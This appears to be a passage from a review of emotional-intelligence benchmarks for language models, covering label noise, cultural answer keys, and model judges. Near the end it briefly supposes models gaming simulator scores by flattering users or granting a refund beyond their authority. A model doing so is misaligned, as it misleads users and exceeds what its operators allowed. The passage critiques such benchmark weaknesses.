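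Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) compared the two kinds of agreement directly in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*. Writers supplied posts with text and images and named the emotion they had expressed. Three readers labelled each of 1,440 posts. The table gives F1 scores for some of the emotions and the average over all six.

| Emotion | Reader with reader | Reader with writer | Majority of readers with writer |
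|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | .82 | .58 | .58 |
| Sadness | .67 | .60 | .63 |
| Anger | .52 | .44 | .47 |
| Surprise | .44 | .35 | .34 |
| Average of six | .57 | .47 | .48 |

Readers agreed with each other more than with the writer, and the gap was widest for joy, the emotion on which readers agreed with each other most. Taking a majority vote of the readers barely improved agreement with the writer, because a vote cancels out mistakes that readers make independently, such as lapses of attention, but keeps the ones they share. Models trained on other posts from the collection scored .51, so they matched the writers about as well as the readers did.

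Bagdon and colleagues traced some of the shared mistakes to the events behind the posts. They asked writers what had happened and readers to guess. The average F1 was .34 when a reader's account was among the least similar to the writer's and .61 when it was among the most similar. Models also improved, from .51 to .60, when they received the writer's description of the event instead of the post. This gives reason to expect better agreement on benchmark scenes, which can be written to include whatever a reader needs. But nobody felt the emotions in an invented scene, so nobody can check whether readers agree on the wrong ones.

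The enISEAR dataset may come closest to offering benchmark scenes with a real answer. It contains 1,001 short descriptions of events that made the writer feel a particular emotion, with the emotion word removed. Five annotators labeled each description with one of seven emotions. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) used the dataset to compare male and female writers. Individual annotators mislabeled 28% of the men's descriptions and 24% of the women's. A majority vote reduced these error rates to 23% and 18%. Voting helped more here than it did for Bagdon and colleagues, but an answer key based on it would still have been wrong for roughly one description in five.

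Those errors wouldn't be evidence against a label that describes how people in general react. One writer felt disgust on reading that hunters had killed a famous lion, but "anger" could still be the most common reaction to such news.

Other studies report similarly modest agreement. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), customers in service conversations reported their own emotions and outsiders labelled the same messages. Agreement between the two sets of labels was 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance.

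With speech, the result depends a lot on how researchers collect the self-reports. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) measured agreement between speakers' and observers' ratings on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. When speakers rated their feelings straight after a monologue, agreement was 0.35 on how pleasant the feelings were and zero on how calm or excited the speaker was. In a second dataset, where actors rated themselves after watching their own recordings, the figures were 0.78 for pleasantness and 0.56 for calm or excitement. El-Tawil and colleagues think the delay probably explains much of the difference. People who watch their own recordings are also partly observers, so the higher figures may reflect agreement between observers.

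A benchmark can take its labels from the writers themselves. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) starts from more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which people named what they felt. The researchers hid the emotion words and asked models to fill the gaps. In one post, someone who has won a film role dreads the director finding out that they can't act, and the hidden word is "afraid". A model that answers "scared" or "anxious" doesn't match the writer's word but has largely understood the post. The researchers therefore also broke each word down into eight basic emotions and compared those, and some models did better on this than on exact words.

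### Wrong labels put a ceiling on scores

*Label noise* means errors or arbitrary choices among the gold labels, and it limits what a score can show. If 10% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a reader who answers every question correctly will score 90%. A model that scores 88% may have almost nothing left to learn, and one that scores 95% must be getting credit for some wrong answers.

Mistakes that annotators share can put models in the wrong order. Suppose a 200-item test has 20 wrong labels. A model that understands every scene scores 180, or 90%. A second model misreads 10 of the correctly labeled scenes and makes the same mistakes as the annotators on the 20 mislabeled ones. It scores 170 + 20 = 190, or 95%, although it understood only 170 scenes. A model that has learned from text by people like the annotators could well share some of their mistakes.

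Datasets outside emotion research also contain wrong labels. According to the newsletter item *labeling errors everywhere*, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated that 3.4% of the examples in ten widely used datasets were mislabelled. *Bad Labels* quotes a paper which found that, with corrected labels, a fairly small rise in the share of originally mislabelled images was enough for a smaller image-recognition model to outperform a larger one. Surge AI's estimate for GoEmotions is about nine times that 3.4%, although the methods differ too much for an exact comparison.

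Nobody knows how many of EmoBench's labels are wrong. An annotator may have disagreed with the label on about 44 items, but that annotator may have misread the scene. If a very perceptive reader agreed with the dissenting annotator on half of these items, that reader would score 89% on the application questions, and differences between models near that level would be hard to interpret.

### Keeping the whole spread of answers

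A benchmark can keep the share of annotators' answers that each option received, rather than reducing them to one label, and compare a model's probabilities with those shares. *EmoS* treats its correct answers as distributions of this kind. *SHALA-LLM* (2026), a method for training models on ambiguous labels, built such distributions from the individual answers in GoEmotions.

The question about Priya shows the difference it makes. The annotators' averages were 0.50 for talking, 0.44 for practising and 0.06 for leaving her alone. One model puts all its confidence in talking. Another gives 0.40 to talking, 0.50 to practising and 0.10 to leaving her alone. A simple score adds up the differences from the annotators' shares, halves the total and subtracts it from 1:

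| | Score with one gold label | Score against the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| All on talking | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 talking, 0.50 practising, 0.10 leaving her alone | 0 | 0.90 |

The second model's answer is much closer to how these annotators saw the situation, but it gets credit for that only when it is scored against the distribution. Scoring that way seems fairer when sensible people disagree about an item.

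The main drawback of label distributions is that they require many annotators. If half of all suitable people would choose an option, the share in a random group of four will typically miss that figure by about 25 percentage points. With 100 people, the typical error falls to 5 points, but labeling 200 items then takes 20,000 answers instead of 800. The GoEmotions subset in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) has 194,412 annotations, but only 3.58 per comment on average. *SHALA-LLM* notes that 27 emotions and a neutral label make such distributions sparse, and maps the emotions to six broader ones.

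A distribution also preserves the annotators' mistakes. If a third of them think "hell yeah my brother" expresses annoyance, a model must give annoyance a third of its probability to get full marks. Scoring against a distribution has the main weakness of consensus scoring too, since a model that was sure a joke had hurt the quiet woman at dinner would again score only 0.25.

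## Is there one correct emotional response across people and cultures?

Annotators may disagree about an item because some of them misread the scene. They may also understand it equally well but differ in what they would advise, or in how people around them usually feel. A single gold label is fair in the first case and somewhat arbitrary in the second, so it matters how often people who understand a scene still give different answers.

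### The case for a single answer

Some answers are wrong almost anywhere. *CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) asked people in six countries how they would feel in 400 situations, including being accepted as a medical student. For that situation, the majority answer was "joy" in five countries and "neutral" in Germany, so a model that answered "guilt" would be wrong in all six.

Emotions also depend in fairly regular ways on how people judge events, as appraisal theories describe. People from two cultures can judge the same event differently, even though the same judgement leads to the same feeling in both. In one of EmoBench's example situations, Anna grew up in a culture where lateness is rude, and Jonah comes from one where punctuality matters little. If Anna is late to meet Jonah, Sabour and colleagues expect her to be embarrassed and him to be unbothered. A reader from either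 culture can work this out, because the scene includes both norms.

For questions about what to do, the best argument for a single correct answer is that some ways of coping work better on average. The GECo's answer key is based on this idea, giving credit for accepting a situation and none for brooding. Relying on the average is sensible for someone who knows little about an upset friend. But a test item usually describes a particular person with a particular problem, and a strategy that works for most people can easily be wrong for that person.

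### Three disputed answers

Fiori and colleagues consider establishing the correct answer the hardest problem in emotional intelligence testing, partly because people differ in how they manage emotions effectively. Their example is an employee who suppresses their anger after negative feedback from a supervisor. Suppression works well for staying on good terms with the boss, but it may not work at all if the goal is to protect the employee's self-esteem and reduce their frustration.

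An added fact could change the answer. If the employee has already accepted another job and won't need a reference, they have much less reason to suppress their anger. Suppose instead that the employee is staying and cares about both the relationship and their self-respect. More facts about the boss might help predict the effects of each response, but they wouldn't determine how much self-respect to give up for a good relationship. On both the STEM and EmoBench, test-takers must choose the "most effective" response and guess what it should achieve.

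The best answer to EmoBench's question about Peter depends more on the relationship. Peter's best friend jokingly tells him that he is the reason their group keeps losing at video games. Models generally chose "I'm sorry. I'll try to improve my skills so we can win," on the grounds that it shows accountability. Sabour and colleagues count this as a mistake. They accept that taking responsibility may be best when the criticism is real, but think gentle humour suits a friend's tease better. The option that best fits this description is "I thought it was just a game, not a battle to death."

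The speaker is clearly a best friend who is joking, so preferring a joke to an apology seems right. It is less clear which joke is best. Another option is "Well, you're not exactly a pro either," and plenty of friends answer a tease with a tease. The apology would be the best answer if Peter had skipped practice before a tournament that mattered to the others and the friend was joking to make a real complaint. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how finer differences in personality affect the answers. For example, they say someone who deals with conflict by joking may feel less anger than a more serious person.

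FACET's question about the best man is harder to defend. The keyed answer is to advise the bride to postpone the wedding, rather than tell her how the groom behaved or suggest that she talk to him. The question leaves out an important fact, which is what the couple have agreed. If the best man knew that they had an open relationship, advising her to postpone could disrupt the wedding for no good reason, and suggesting that she talk to the groom would be better. If he knew that they had promised to be faithful, he would have a strong case for telling her the truth, since she is a close friend and has asked him directly. In both cases, advising her to postpone avoids her question. Even readers who knew all the facts could disagree about how much he owes the bride and how much he owes the groom.

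Lv and colleagues describe these questions as governed by globally recognised social norms. They point out that, across nine models, the gap between a model's Chinese and English scores on these questions was almost unrelated to its overall gap between the two languages (correlation −0.10). But FACET uses the same gold labels in both languages, so the correlation is evidence about the models and can't show that Chinese and English speakers would give the bride the same advice.

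An item can lack a single answer for two reasons. The scene may leave out details, as in Peter's question, where a few more would rule out the alternatives. People may also agree on every detail and still differ about what matters most, as with the employee and the best man, so adding detail to those scenes won't produce a single answer.

### The same questions in six countries

Belay and colleagues used their benchmark, CuLEmo, to test how far answers differ between countries. They collected situations they expected to produce different emotions in the United States, the United Arab Emirates, Germany, Ethiopia, India and Mexico. They translated the questions before anyone labelled them, and native speakers checked the translations. At least five people from each country then chose from joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and neutral, and the majority answer became that country's gold label.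 The table shows four of the questions.

| Situation | US | UAE | Germany | Ethiopia | India | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You did not tip the waiter | guilt | neutral | neutral | guilt | guilt | guilt |
| Someone insults someone's religion | neutral | anger | neutral | anger | neutral | anger |
| Your parents arrange your marriage without asking you | anger | anger | neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral |
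| You are accepted as a medical student | joy | joy | neutral | joy | joy | joy |

The share of questions on which two countries' labels matched ranged from 29% (Germany and India) to 55% (Ethiopia and the UAE, and Germany and the UAE). Belay and colleagues conclude that the same event can evoke different emotions in different cultures. That is surely true, but several other things could also have lowered the agreement.

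The German labels are the most suspicious, because they are neutral for 87% of the questions, including the ones about medical school and the arranged marriage. Most Germans would probably feel something if their parents arranged a marriage for them. It is more likely that the German annotators used "neutral" for anything short of a strong emotion, or that some of them answered carelessly. The UAE labels are 58% neutral. Even if the two sets of labels were unrelated, both would be neutral on about half the questions (0.87 × 0.58), so their 55% agreement is weak evidence that people in the two countries respond alike.

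Small panels add random differences between countries' labels. Suppose that 60% of people in each of two countries would feel angry in some situation and 40% would feel neutral. The majority label from a panel of five would be "anger" about 68% of the time and "neutral" about 32%. The two countries' labels would then match only about 57% of the time (0.683² + 0.317²), even though the same share of people would feel angry in both. A second panel from each country would have shown how much of the disagreement was due to chance.

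Translating short, plain questions is probably a smaller problem, but the answer options have to be translated too. Belay and colleagues mention that Amharic, the language of their Ethiopian questions, has no exact word for "surprise". Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) machine-translated 271 English emotion words for *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* and got only 210 different words in Chinese, 246 in Japanese and 247 in Spanish. If an option covers a wider range of feelings in one language than in another, people who feel the same may choose different labels.

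*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents CEDAR, a larger benchmark that covers seven languages. Its example of a cultural difference is white lanterns, which suggest mourning to many East Asian viewers but may look peaceful or even festive to others. The researchers started with about 42,000 short scenes, kept those for which three language models predicted different emotions in different languages, and selected the ones with the widest predicted differences. At least five native speakers of each language then set the gold labels.

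CEDAR's final labels come from people, so they are better evidence of cultural differences than the models' predictions. But Dai and colleagues excluded scenes for which the models predicted the same emotion everywhere, and CuLEmo's questions were also chosen to bring out cultural differences. Neither benchmark can therefore show how common these differences are in everyday situations.

### Do models apply one culture's norms to everyone?

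Havaldar and colleagues concluded in 2023 that language models largely reflect Western emotional norms. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 19 questions about situations in which psychologists had found cultural differences, such as guests keeping their shoes on in the house. Some prompts were in English and named the country, while others were in the local language. Eight volunteers, two for each of four languages, rated how well the answers matched what a native speaker would say. English answers got the highest ratings. For Chinese and Japanese, an English prompt that named the country got higher-rated answers than one in the local language.

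One of Havaldar and colleagues' examples may be a translation fault. They asked GPT-4 how it would feel about confronting a friend in the friend's home. When told in English that it lived in Japan, GPT-4 answered that it would be nervous. When asked in Japanese, it called the experience fun and exciting, which the researchers treat as culturally inappropriate. But the Japanese question used the word *taiketsu*, which can mean a contest as well as a confrontation, so the answer may describe two friends playing a game, which would make it quite sensible.

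Havaldar and colleagues also studied how smaller models represent emotion words. The distances between emotion words in separate English and Japanese models were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06. In a single multilingual model, the correlation was 0.49. They take this as a sign that multilingual training pulls other languages' emotion words towards English. Some of the increase may instead be because the separate models learned from different collections of text.

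In CuLEmo's published examples, GPT-4 gave nearly the same answer for every country. It predicted guilt about the missing tip and anger about the arranged marriage in all six, even though the prompt named the country. A model with a single set of norms would likely answer this way, but so would one that understood cultural differences in general and thought these situations would upset people everywhere.

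Low scores in a language don't necessarily mean that a model misunderstands the culture. GPT-4 matched 54% of the Ethiopian labels when Belay and colleagues asked in English and 29% when they asked in Amharic. Both prompts named Ethiopia and the gold labels were the same, so the 25-point difference must come from how well the model handles Amharic. On the UAE's questions, the smaller Ministral-8B scored 61% in English and 6% in Arabic. It also had the best score of any model on the German questions, 72%, but always answering "neutral" would have scored 87%.

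CEDAR shows a similar effect. On the questions with images, Gemma 3 27B matched 30% of the Japanese labels when instructed in Japanese, 44% when instructed in English and 39% when instructed in Arabic. Dai and colleagues suggest that matching the languages may bring out cultural stereotypes. Since the scenes and labels stayed the same, it seems more likely that the model followed English instructions better.

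Another of their results is better evidence of a difference in norms. On the text questions, models chose sadness or embarrassment about 20 percentage points less often than Japanese speakers did, a gap that appeared in no other language. The models may well have missed something about how Japanese people react, although a broad Japanese translation of "embarrassment" could also explain the gap.

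Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, separated the culture of the person who had the experience from the culture the model was told to adopt. They used 5,250 descriptions of emotional events from an international survey of students, with 350 from each of 15 countries. The students reported whether they felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame or guilt. Six models judged every event 15 times, each time as a person from a different country, for a total of 472,500 answers.

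GPT-4o's average accuracy varied little with the nationality it adopted, staying between 72% and 75%. It varied much more with the country where the event happened, from 62% for Chinese events to 80% for Austrian and Malawian ones. Taking the role of a Chinese person raised accuracy on Chinese events to 67%, but matching the role to the event's country brought little or no gain for most other countries.

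GPT-4o did better on events from Malawi, Honduras and India than on those from the United States (73%) and Sweden (69%), so the results don't simply show that models understand Western feelings and misunderstand everyone else's. Differences in how people wrote may explain part of the pattern, since a student's detailed description of an event is easier to understand than a few words. Turdubaeva and Lee also worked entirely with English translations, so they can't tell whether the Chinese events were hard because of cultural norms or because meaning was lost in translation.

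The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The studies give fairly good evidence that the models adjusted too little when told where someone lived, but weaker evidence about whose norms they followed. GPT-4 matched the Mexican labels slightly more often than the American ones.

### Better ways to ask

Stating the goal would help most with Fiori and colleagues' example. The test-taker could have to choose the response that would best preserve the employee's relationship with the boss over the next year. The answer would still be uncertain, but researchers could check it by following real employees. However, the test-taker would no longer have to work out what the employee wants, and chatbots need that skill because people who ask them for advice often don't state their goals. A benchmark could still test this skill by including clues to the goal in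 the scene, such as a mention of an upcoming promotion.

The same approach works for norms, as in the scene about Anna and Jonah. If the scene specifies who considers lateness rude, readers don't need to come from a particular country to understand the reaction. This is a useful test of whether a model can apply a norm it has been given, but it doesn't show whether the model already knows the norm.

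Accepting several answers suits items like the best man's, where two options are hard to separate. The key could give credit for both postponing the wedding and talking to the groom. But with six options, a random guess would then be right a third of the time instead of a sixth. Item writers would also need a rule for when an answer is good enough, or they could defend any doubtful key by accepting more answers.

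Belay and colleagues and Dai and colleagues set a separate answer key for each country or language. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025) applies this idea to replies by asking annotators to describe their cultural background and then choose the reply whose style best suits the culture they grew up in. Separate keys avoid treating one country's habits as everyone's, but each key still follows a majority, so someone who disagrees with most of their compatriots is marked wrong. Languages are also a rough substitute for cultures. As Havaldar and colleagues note, people speak Spanish in both Spain and Mexico, and a single Spanish key may fit neither country well.

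Another possibility is to ask only for the worst option. People who can't agree whether to talk to Priya about her failed driving test or offer to practise with her might all agree that telling a joke would be worse. EmoBench's annotators gave points only to the options they favoured, so we can't tell from their votes how often this happens. The method also wouldn't always work, because some readers would say the worst thing the best man could do is lie to the bride, while others would say it is telling her everything the night before her wedding. When people do agree, the worst option may be so obvious that nearly every model gets it right.

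For questions about feelings, the best remedy is probably to name the group. For example, a large survey could answer the question "What would most adults in Ethiopia feel if someone insulted another person's religion?" Telling a model where it lives is a weaker version of this. In Belay and colleagues' tables, doing so in English raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0 to 6 points, depending on the country. They report in the text that GPT-4 gained 21 points in Hindi, but their tables show 41% accuracy without the country and 40% with it. Neither they nor Turdubaeva and Lee asked models directly what most people in a country would say, which might have worked better than asking models to play a role.

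A label that is correct for a group can still be wrong for the person a model is talking to. Dai and colleagues warn against using their labels as rules for profiling individuals. CuLEmo's Mexican label for the arranged marriage is "neutral", but a Mexican user whose parents have just arranged her marriage may be furious. If she says she is, the model should go by her account.

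## How are free replies graded when there is no answer key?

A model that can pick the best reply to Priya from a list might still write her a bad one, so benchmark makers began to have models write their own replies and, later, hold whole conversations. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, 2026) gives a reason for the longer format, since most of the human-like behaviours it studied, such as showing empathy and building a relationship, first appeared only after several turns.

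When a test has no correct option to mark, its gold label is a *rubric* (a written description of what earns credit), a preference between two replies, or the reaction of a simulated person. Paech (2023) scored the original EQ-Bench with a short program that compared numbers, but tests with free replies usually need a *model judge*, a language model that grades or compares other models' replies.

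### EmotionQueen's yes-or-no grades

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *EmotionQueen*, had GPT-4 write 10,000 short statements about achievements, family and friends, health, money and accidents. Each statement belongs to one of four tasks:

| Task | What the user mentions | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Key event | Visiting a sick mother, then going to the supermarket | Asks if the mother is okay |
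| Mixed events | A promotion that means moving to a new city | Congratulates the user and asks about the move |
| Implicit emotion | Being busy with work all day | Asks if the user feels overwhelmed |
| Intention | Being busy with work all day | Asks if the user has eaten and offers to order food |

For each statement, a model can earn one point for recognising the event, emotion or intention (PASS) and one for an empathetic reply (WIN). GPT-4 scored each as 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues avoided a five-point scale because they thought it too hard to tell a 3 from a 4 objectively.

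The same statement from a tired user appears in two of the tasks, with a different ideal reply in each. Someone who has worked all day might welcome either reply, and nothing in the statement favours one, so the label depends on which task the statement was filed under. The key-event task has a similar problem. If a user says they ran into an old classmate on the way to buy medicine, the model is supposed to ask about the medicine, even though the user may have wanted to talk about the classmate.

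EmotionQueen shows why free replies are worth testing, because recognition alone was clearly not enough for a good reply. Nine of the eleven models scored about 90% or more on PASS, which measures recognition, but their scores on WIN, which measures reply quality, ranged from 50% to 88%. When users mentioned two equally important events, GPT-3.5 recognised both 93% of the time but replied well to both only 28% of the time. Models that recognised more still tended to reply better. Their overall ranks on PASS and WIN correlate at about 0.83, so Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding that the two scores are almost unrelated.

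GPT-4 ranked fifth when it graded all the models' replies, including its own, so any preference for its own replies was not strong enough to put it first. Chen and colleagues also had three psychology graduate students grade a sample of the replies by the same rules. But they replaced any statement on which the students agreed too little, and those are the cases where a model judge most needs checking.

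### EQ-Bench 3 and its Elo ratings

EQ-Bench 3, released in 2025, has 45 scenarios on topics such as parenting, quarrelling couples and tension at work. In the role-plays, the model writes what it and the other people are thinking and feeling before it replies, and afterwards it reviews its own performance. In other tasks, it analyses a transcript. Most of the role-plays use prewritten user messages over three turns, so the user's next message doesn't depend on how the model just replied.

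The default judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7, is a model from February 2025 and can grade the transcripts in two ways. In the rubric pass, it scores each transcript on several criteria, and the program converts these scores to a total out of 100. In the pairwise pass, it compares two models' transcripts of the same scenario and decides which is better, and by how much, on eight criteria, including empathy, depth of insight, and whether the model validated or challenged the user appropriately. The judge also scores traits such as warmth, safety and moralising, which EQ-Bench displays but leaves out of the ranking.

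The program turns the pairwise results into an *Elo rating*, a ranking score computed from many comparisons. Chess players have long used such ratings. If two models have ratings *A* and *B*, the expected result for the first is

expected = 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*) / 400))

A sample run in EQ-Bench's documentation gives Mistral Medium 3 a rating of 1273 and Mistral Large 1127. The gap is 146 points, so the formula predicts that Medium will win about 70% of the comparisons. In the simplest form of Elo, each new result then moves the ratings:

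new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how far one comparison can move a rating. With a *K* of 32, a win for Medium would raise its rating by 32 × (1 − 0.70), or about 10 points, and lower Large's by the same amount. If Large won instead, it would gain 32 × (1 − 0.30), or about 22 points, because the result was more surprising. Medium would then be rated about 1251 and Large about 1149. EQ-Bench uses a related method, the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that best fit all the comparisons together instead of updating them after each one.

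An Elo rating can't show whether any of the replies were good, because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to every rating on a leaderboard would leave all the predictions unchanged. Suppose Priya tells two models about her failed driving test. One replies that some people aren't meant to drive, and the other gives the same answer with an apology. The judge might prefer the apologetic reply every time, which would give that model a much higher rating, even though Priya would be better off with neither reply.

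Small differences in rating mean little. One listing of EQ-Bench results has Grok 4.1 Thinking at 1586 and Grok 4.1 at 1585. With a one-point lead, the higher-rated model is expected to win 50.1% of comparisons between the two, so they are effectively tied.

The rubric score is meant to be an absolute measure, but it also depends on the judge's standards. In the sample run, Mistral Medium 3 scored 83.7 and Large scored 76.8, with Medium itself as the judge. The run only demonstrates the software, so it isn't evidence about either model, but it does show how easily a model being tested can also end up as the judge.

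### Simulated users

A prewritten user can't be comforted or annoyed by what a model says. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the script with a language model playing someone who wants support. Its test, SAGE, gives this simulated user a personality, a background story, a goal and a hidden intention, such as wanting to vent without getting advice.

After each reply from the tested model, the simulated user answers a fixed series of questions about how the reply would affect someone in its position. It then updates a number for its current emotion, records its private thoughts, and writes its next message. The final emotion number is the score for that conversation, and a model's overall score is its average over 100 conversations.

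GPT-4o's March 2025 version ranked first of 18 models with an average score of 79.9, while its August 2024 version scored 31.8. Models with similar averages can differ in consistency. DeepSeek-R1 scored 53.7 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 54.8, but R1 had more complete successes (31 against 19) and more failures (28 against 24). A developer who worries most about leaving users in distress would want to see the failures separately.

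Zhang and colleagues checked the simulated emotions in several ways. Across ten models, the emotion scores correlated at 0.82 with ratings on a questionnaire about helping relationships, and at 0.79 with ratings of how natural, attentive and supportive the conversations were. But DeepSeek-V3 supplied both sets of ratings and played the simulated user, so the correlations mainly show that it was consistent with itself. Four different simulators also ranked the models similarly, with correlations from 0.84 to 0.94. This is more reassuring, although models trained on similar text could make the same mistakes about people.

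The human check is better evidence. Four annotators read 100 points in the conversations and said whether the user's emotion should go up or down. SAGE matched individual annotators 85% of the time and their majority 90% of the time, while the annotators matched each other 79% of the time. The simulator therefore predicts onlookers' expectations fairly well, but the annotators judged only the direction of each change, and the score also depends on its size.

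SAGE covers only people seeking support, and a model could do well on it by being agreeable. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds scenes in which agreeing is the wrong thing to do. In its 213 test scenarios, the model must comfort someone, build rapport, repair trust after its own mistake, or hold a boundary while the user applies pressure. The simulated user tracks how upset it is and how much it trusts the model, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

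Each scenario has a starting state, a realistic good outcome and a clear failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed these states under a written rubric, and a second model checked them. Suppose a furious customer starts with anger at 80 and trust at 10, and a good outcome would be anger at 30 and trust at 50. If the conversation ends with anger at 50 and trust at 20, the tested model has covered 30 of the 50 points on anger (0.6) and 10 of the 40 on trust (0.25). If anger and trust have equal weight, it scores about 0.43, where 1 is a good outcome, 0 is no change and −1 is failure.

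This treats a modest improvement in a hard scene fairly, but the score has no separate term for whether the model held its boundary. The model could lower the customer's anger and raise their trust by agreeing to a refund it has no authority to give. The instructions to the simulated user have to prevent this. They probably do to some extent, because the 15 tested models did worse under pressure than at comforting people or building rapport.

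Zhu and colleagues also used the simulator's reactions as a reward for training. This raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from −22.4 to +22.4 on EIBench, where 100 is full success. Its score also rose by 12.4 points on SAGE and by 21% on EQ-Bench 3, so it evidently learned more than how to get good reactions from one simulator. But other language models grade those tests too, so it may still have learned only what language models rate highly.

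### Spoken replies

Speech adds tone, volume and pauses, so the same words can sound comforting or bored. *EmoS*, a 2026 project on spoken models unrelated to the video benchmark of the same name, tests judges of spoken replies. DeepSeek-R1 wrote four replies to each user, aiming at grades from 1 to 4. A 1 is incoherent or mechanical, a 2 is correct but cold, a 3 is empathetic and appropriate, and a 4 shows exceptional skill. Speech software then turned the text into audio, and five experts selected about 4,000 samples on which agreement was high.

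A judge passes an item if it gives a reply exactly the intended grade. Random guessing scored 26%, GPT-4o Audio 53%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 54% and six graduate students 86%. The researchers trained their own judge on similar material, and it scored 84%. They take these results as a reason not to rely on general-purpose models as judges.

In the paper's own test on 531 samples of real conversation from YouTube, the trained judge's accuracy fell to 63%, although it still beat Gemini (43%) and GPT-4o Audio (36%). Training had raised its accuracy by 47 percentage points on synthetic speech, but by only 25 points on real speech. Roughly half of the gain on synthetic speech may therefore have come from learning how DeepSeek-R1 writes replies meant to score a 2 or a 4, or how the speech software sounds.

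Counting only exact matches can also make a judge look worse than it is. A judge that gave every 4 a 3, every 3 a 2 and every 2 a 1 would be right only about the replies that deserved a 1, but it would almost never rank a worse reply above a better one. Gemini's 54% is a poor result for assigning grades by this rubric, but it doesn't measure how well Gemini would choose between two replies.

### Do model judges agree with people?

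How closely a model judge agrees with people depends on which people it is compared with. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges with communication experts and paid online workers. All three groups read 200 conversations in which one person shares a problem and another tries to help, then answered 21 questions, such as whether the helper encouraged the person to say more. The study measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

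| Who agrees with whom | Median kappa |
|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the experts | 0.60 |
| Online workers with the experts | 0.33 |

The figure for online workers is the median from the paper's detailed results, but its discussion gives 0.20. Either way, the model's ratings matched the experts' much more closely than the workers' ratings did. The workers also gave higher ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, perhaps because they credited helpers for meaning well.

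The model was best at spotting behavior that is visible in the text. Its kappa with the experts was 0.86 for encouraging the person to say more, which a helper mostly does by asking questions. For dismissing the person's emotions, its kappa was only 0.17, while pairs of experts reached 0.35 to 0.51. A judge that misses dismissive replies could give a high grade to a model that hurts people.

The experts agreed little with the people who had received the support. On questions the recipients had also rated, the experts' median kappa with them was 0.11, compared with 0.33 for the online workers. A model that closely follows the experts may well agree just as little with recipients. Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and workers may give similar ratings only because both are generous out of politeness. That could explain a good part of the difference, because kappa falls when one group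 rates everything higher than the other. But the recipients may really have felt understood, and the experts may have marked down replies that had worked.

AttuneBench tests whether a model can predict which replies a person will prefer. Participants annotated their own conversations with language models. At each turn, they compared the original reply, a second one written after the model had learned their preferences, and one they had drafted themselves. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the eleven models tested, picked the participant's preferred reply from a pair 64.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average correlation with the participants' rankings was slightly negative.

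People might not do much better. In a pilot with seven conversations, three outside annotators got between 50% and 72% of the pairs right. Participants may also have favoured a reply because they had written it. But model judges are meant to stand in for users, and they do this poorly if they can barely identify which reply a user wanted.

Lubrano and colleagues had Mistral Large grade the replies that the tested models drafted. Its grades correlated at no more than 0.25 with any of the benchmark's other measures. When the models had to write out their reasoning, three received better grades for their drafts but became no better at predicting preferences. Lubrano and colleagues think the grades reflect the surface quality of the writing, and exclude them from the overall score.

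Model judges agree least with people on role-play for entertainment. RP-Bench, a community project, collected 2,013 votes from 338 people on 20 models. The correlations between model judges' rankings and the community's ranged from −0.31 to −0.07. With so few models, these figures are not clearly different from zero, but they make strong agreement very unlikely. Role-play voters may care more about an engaging story than about empathy, so the result is only indirect evidence about emotional support.

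### Length, order and familiar style

Model judges tend to prefer longer replies. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues) separates a reply's chance of being preferred into its desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and the amount of information it contains, which does. A longer reply can therefore be preferred for its information without being more correct or trustworthy. In emotional conversations, the extra information may be a fault, since someone who has just been bereaved probably doesn't want a long reply.

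EQ-Bench 3 truncates replies before its pairwise comparisons to limit the judge's bias toward longer ones. This keeps the judge from rewarding padding, but also from penalising it. The judge may also miss the best or worst sentence of a long reply if it comes at the end.

The order in which a judge reads two replies also affects its verdict. *Judging the Judges* (2025) examined 15 model judges in more than 150,000 evaluations of general tasks and found that this position bias was not due to chance and depended strongly on the difference in quality between the answers. Order presumably matters most when two replies are about equally good, and those are the comparisons that separate neighbouring models on a leaderboard. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the judge picks the same reply twice.

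Judges may also favour replies that resemble their own. In AttuneBench, all eleven models except Claude Opus 4.6 favoured their own draft over the participant's edited reply. EQ-Bench 3's ranking could therefore favour Claude models, or any model that writes like Claude. Its software accepts other judges, so researchers could check for this bias by repeating the comparisons with judges from several companies.

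Flattery is harder to rule out. A judge that rewards validation may also reward a model for telling users they are right. EQ-Bench 3 tries to prevent this with its criterion about appropriate challenge, and EIBench with its scenes about boundaries. But a criterion helps only if the judge applies it well. Researchers could test this by adding a line of unearned praise to good replies and checking whether the scores rise.

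### Is comparing replies more reliable than rating them?

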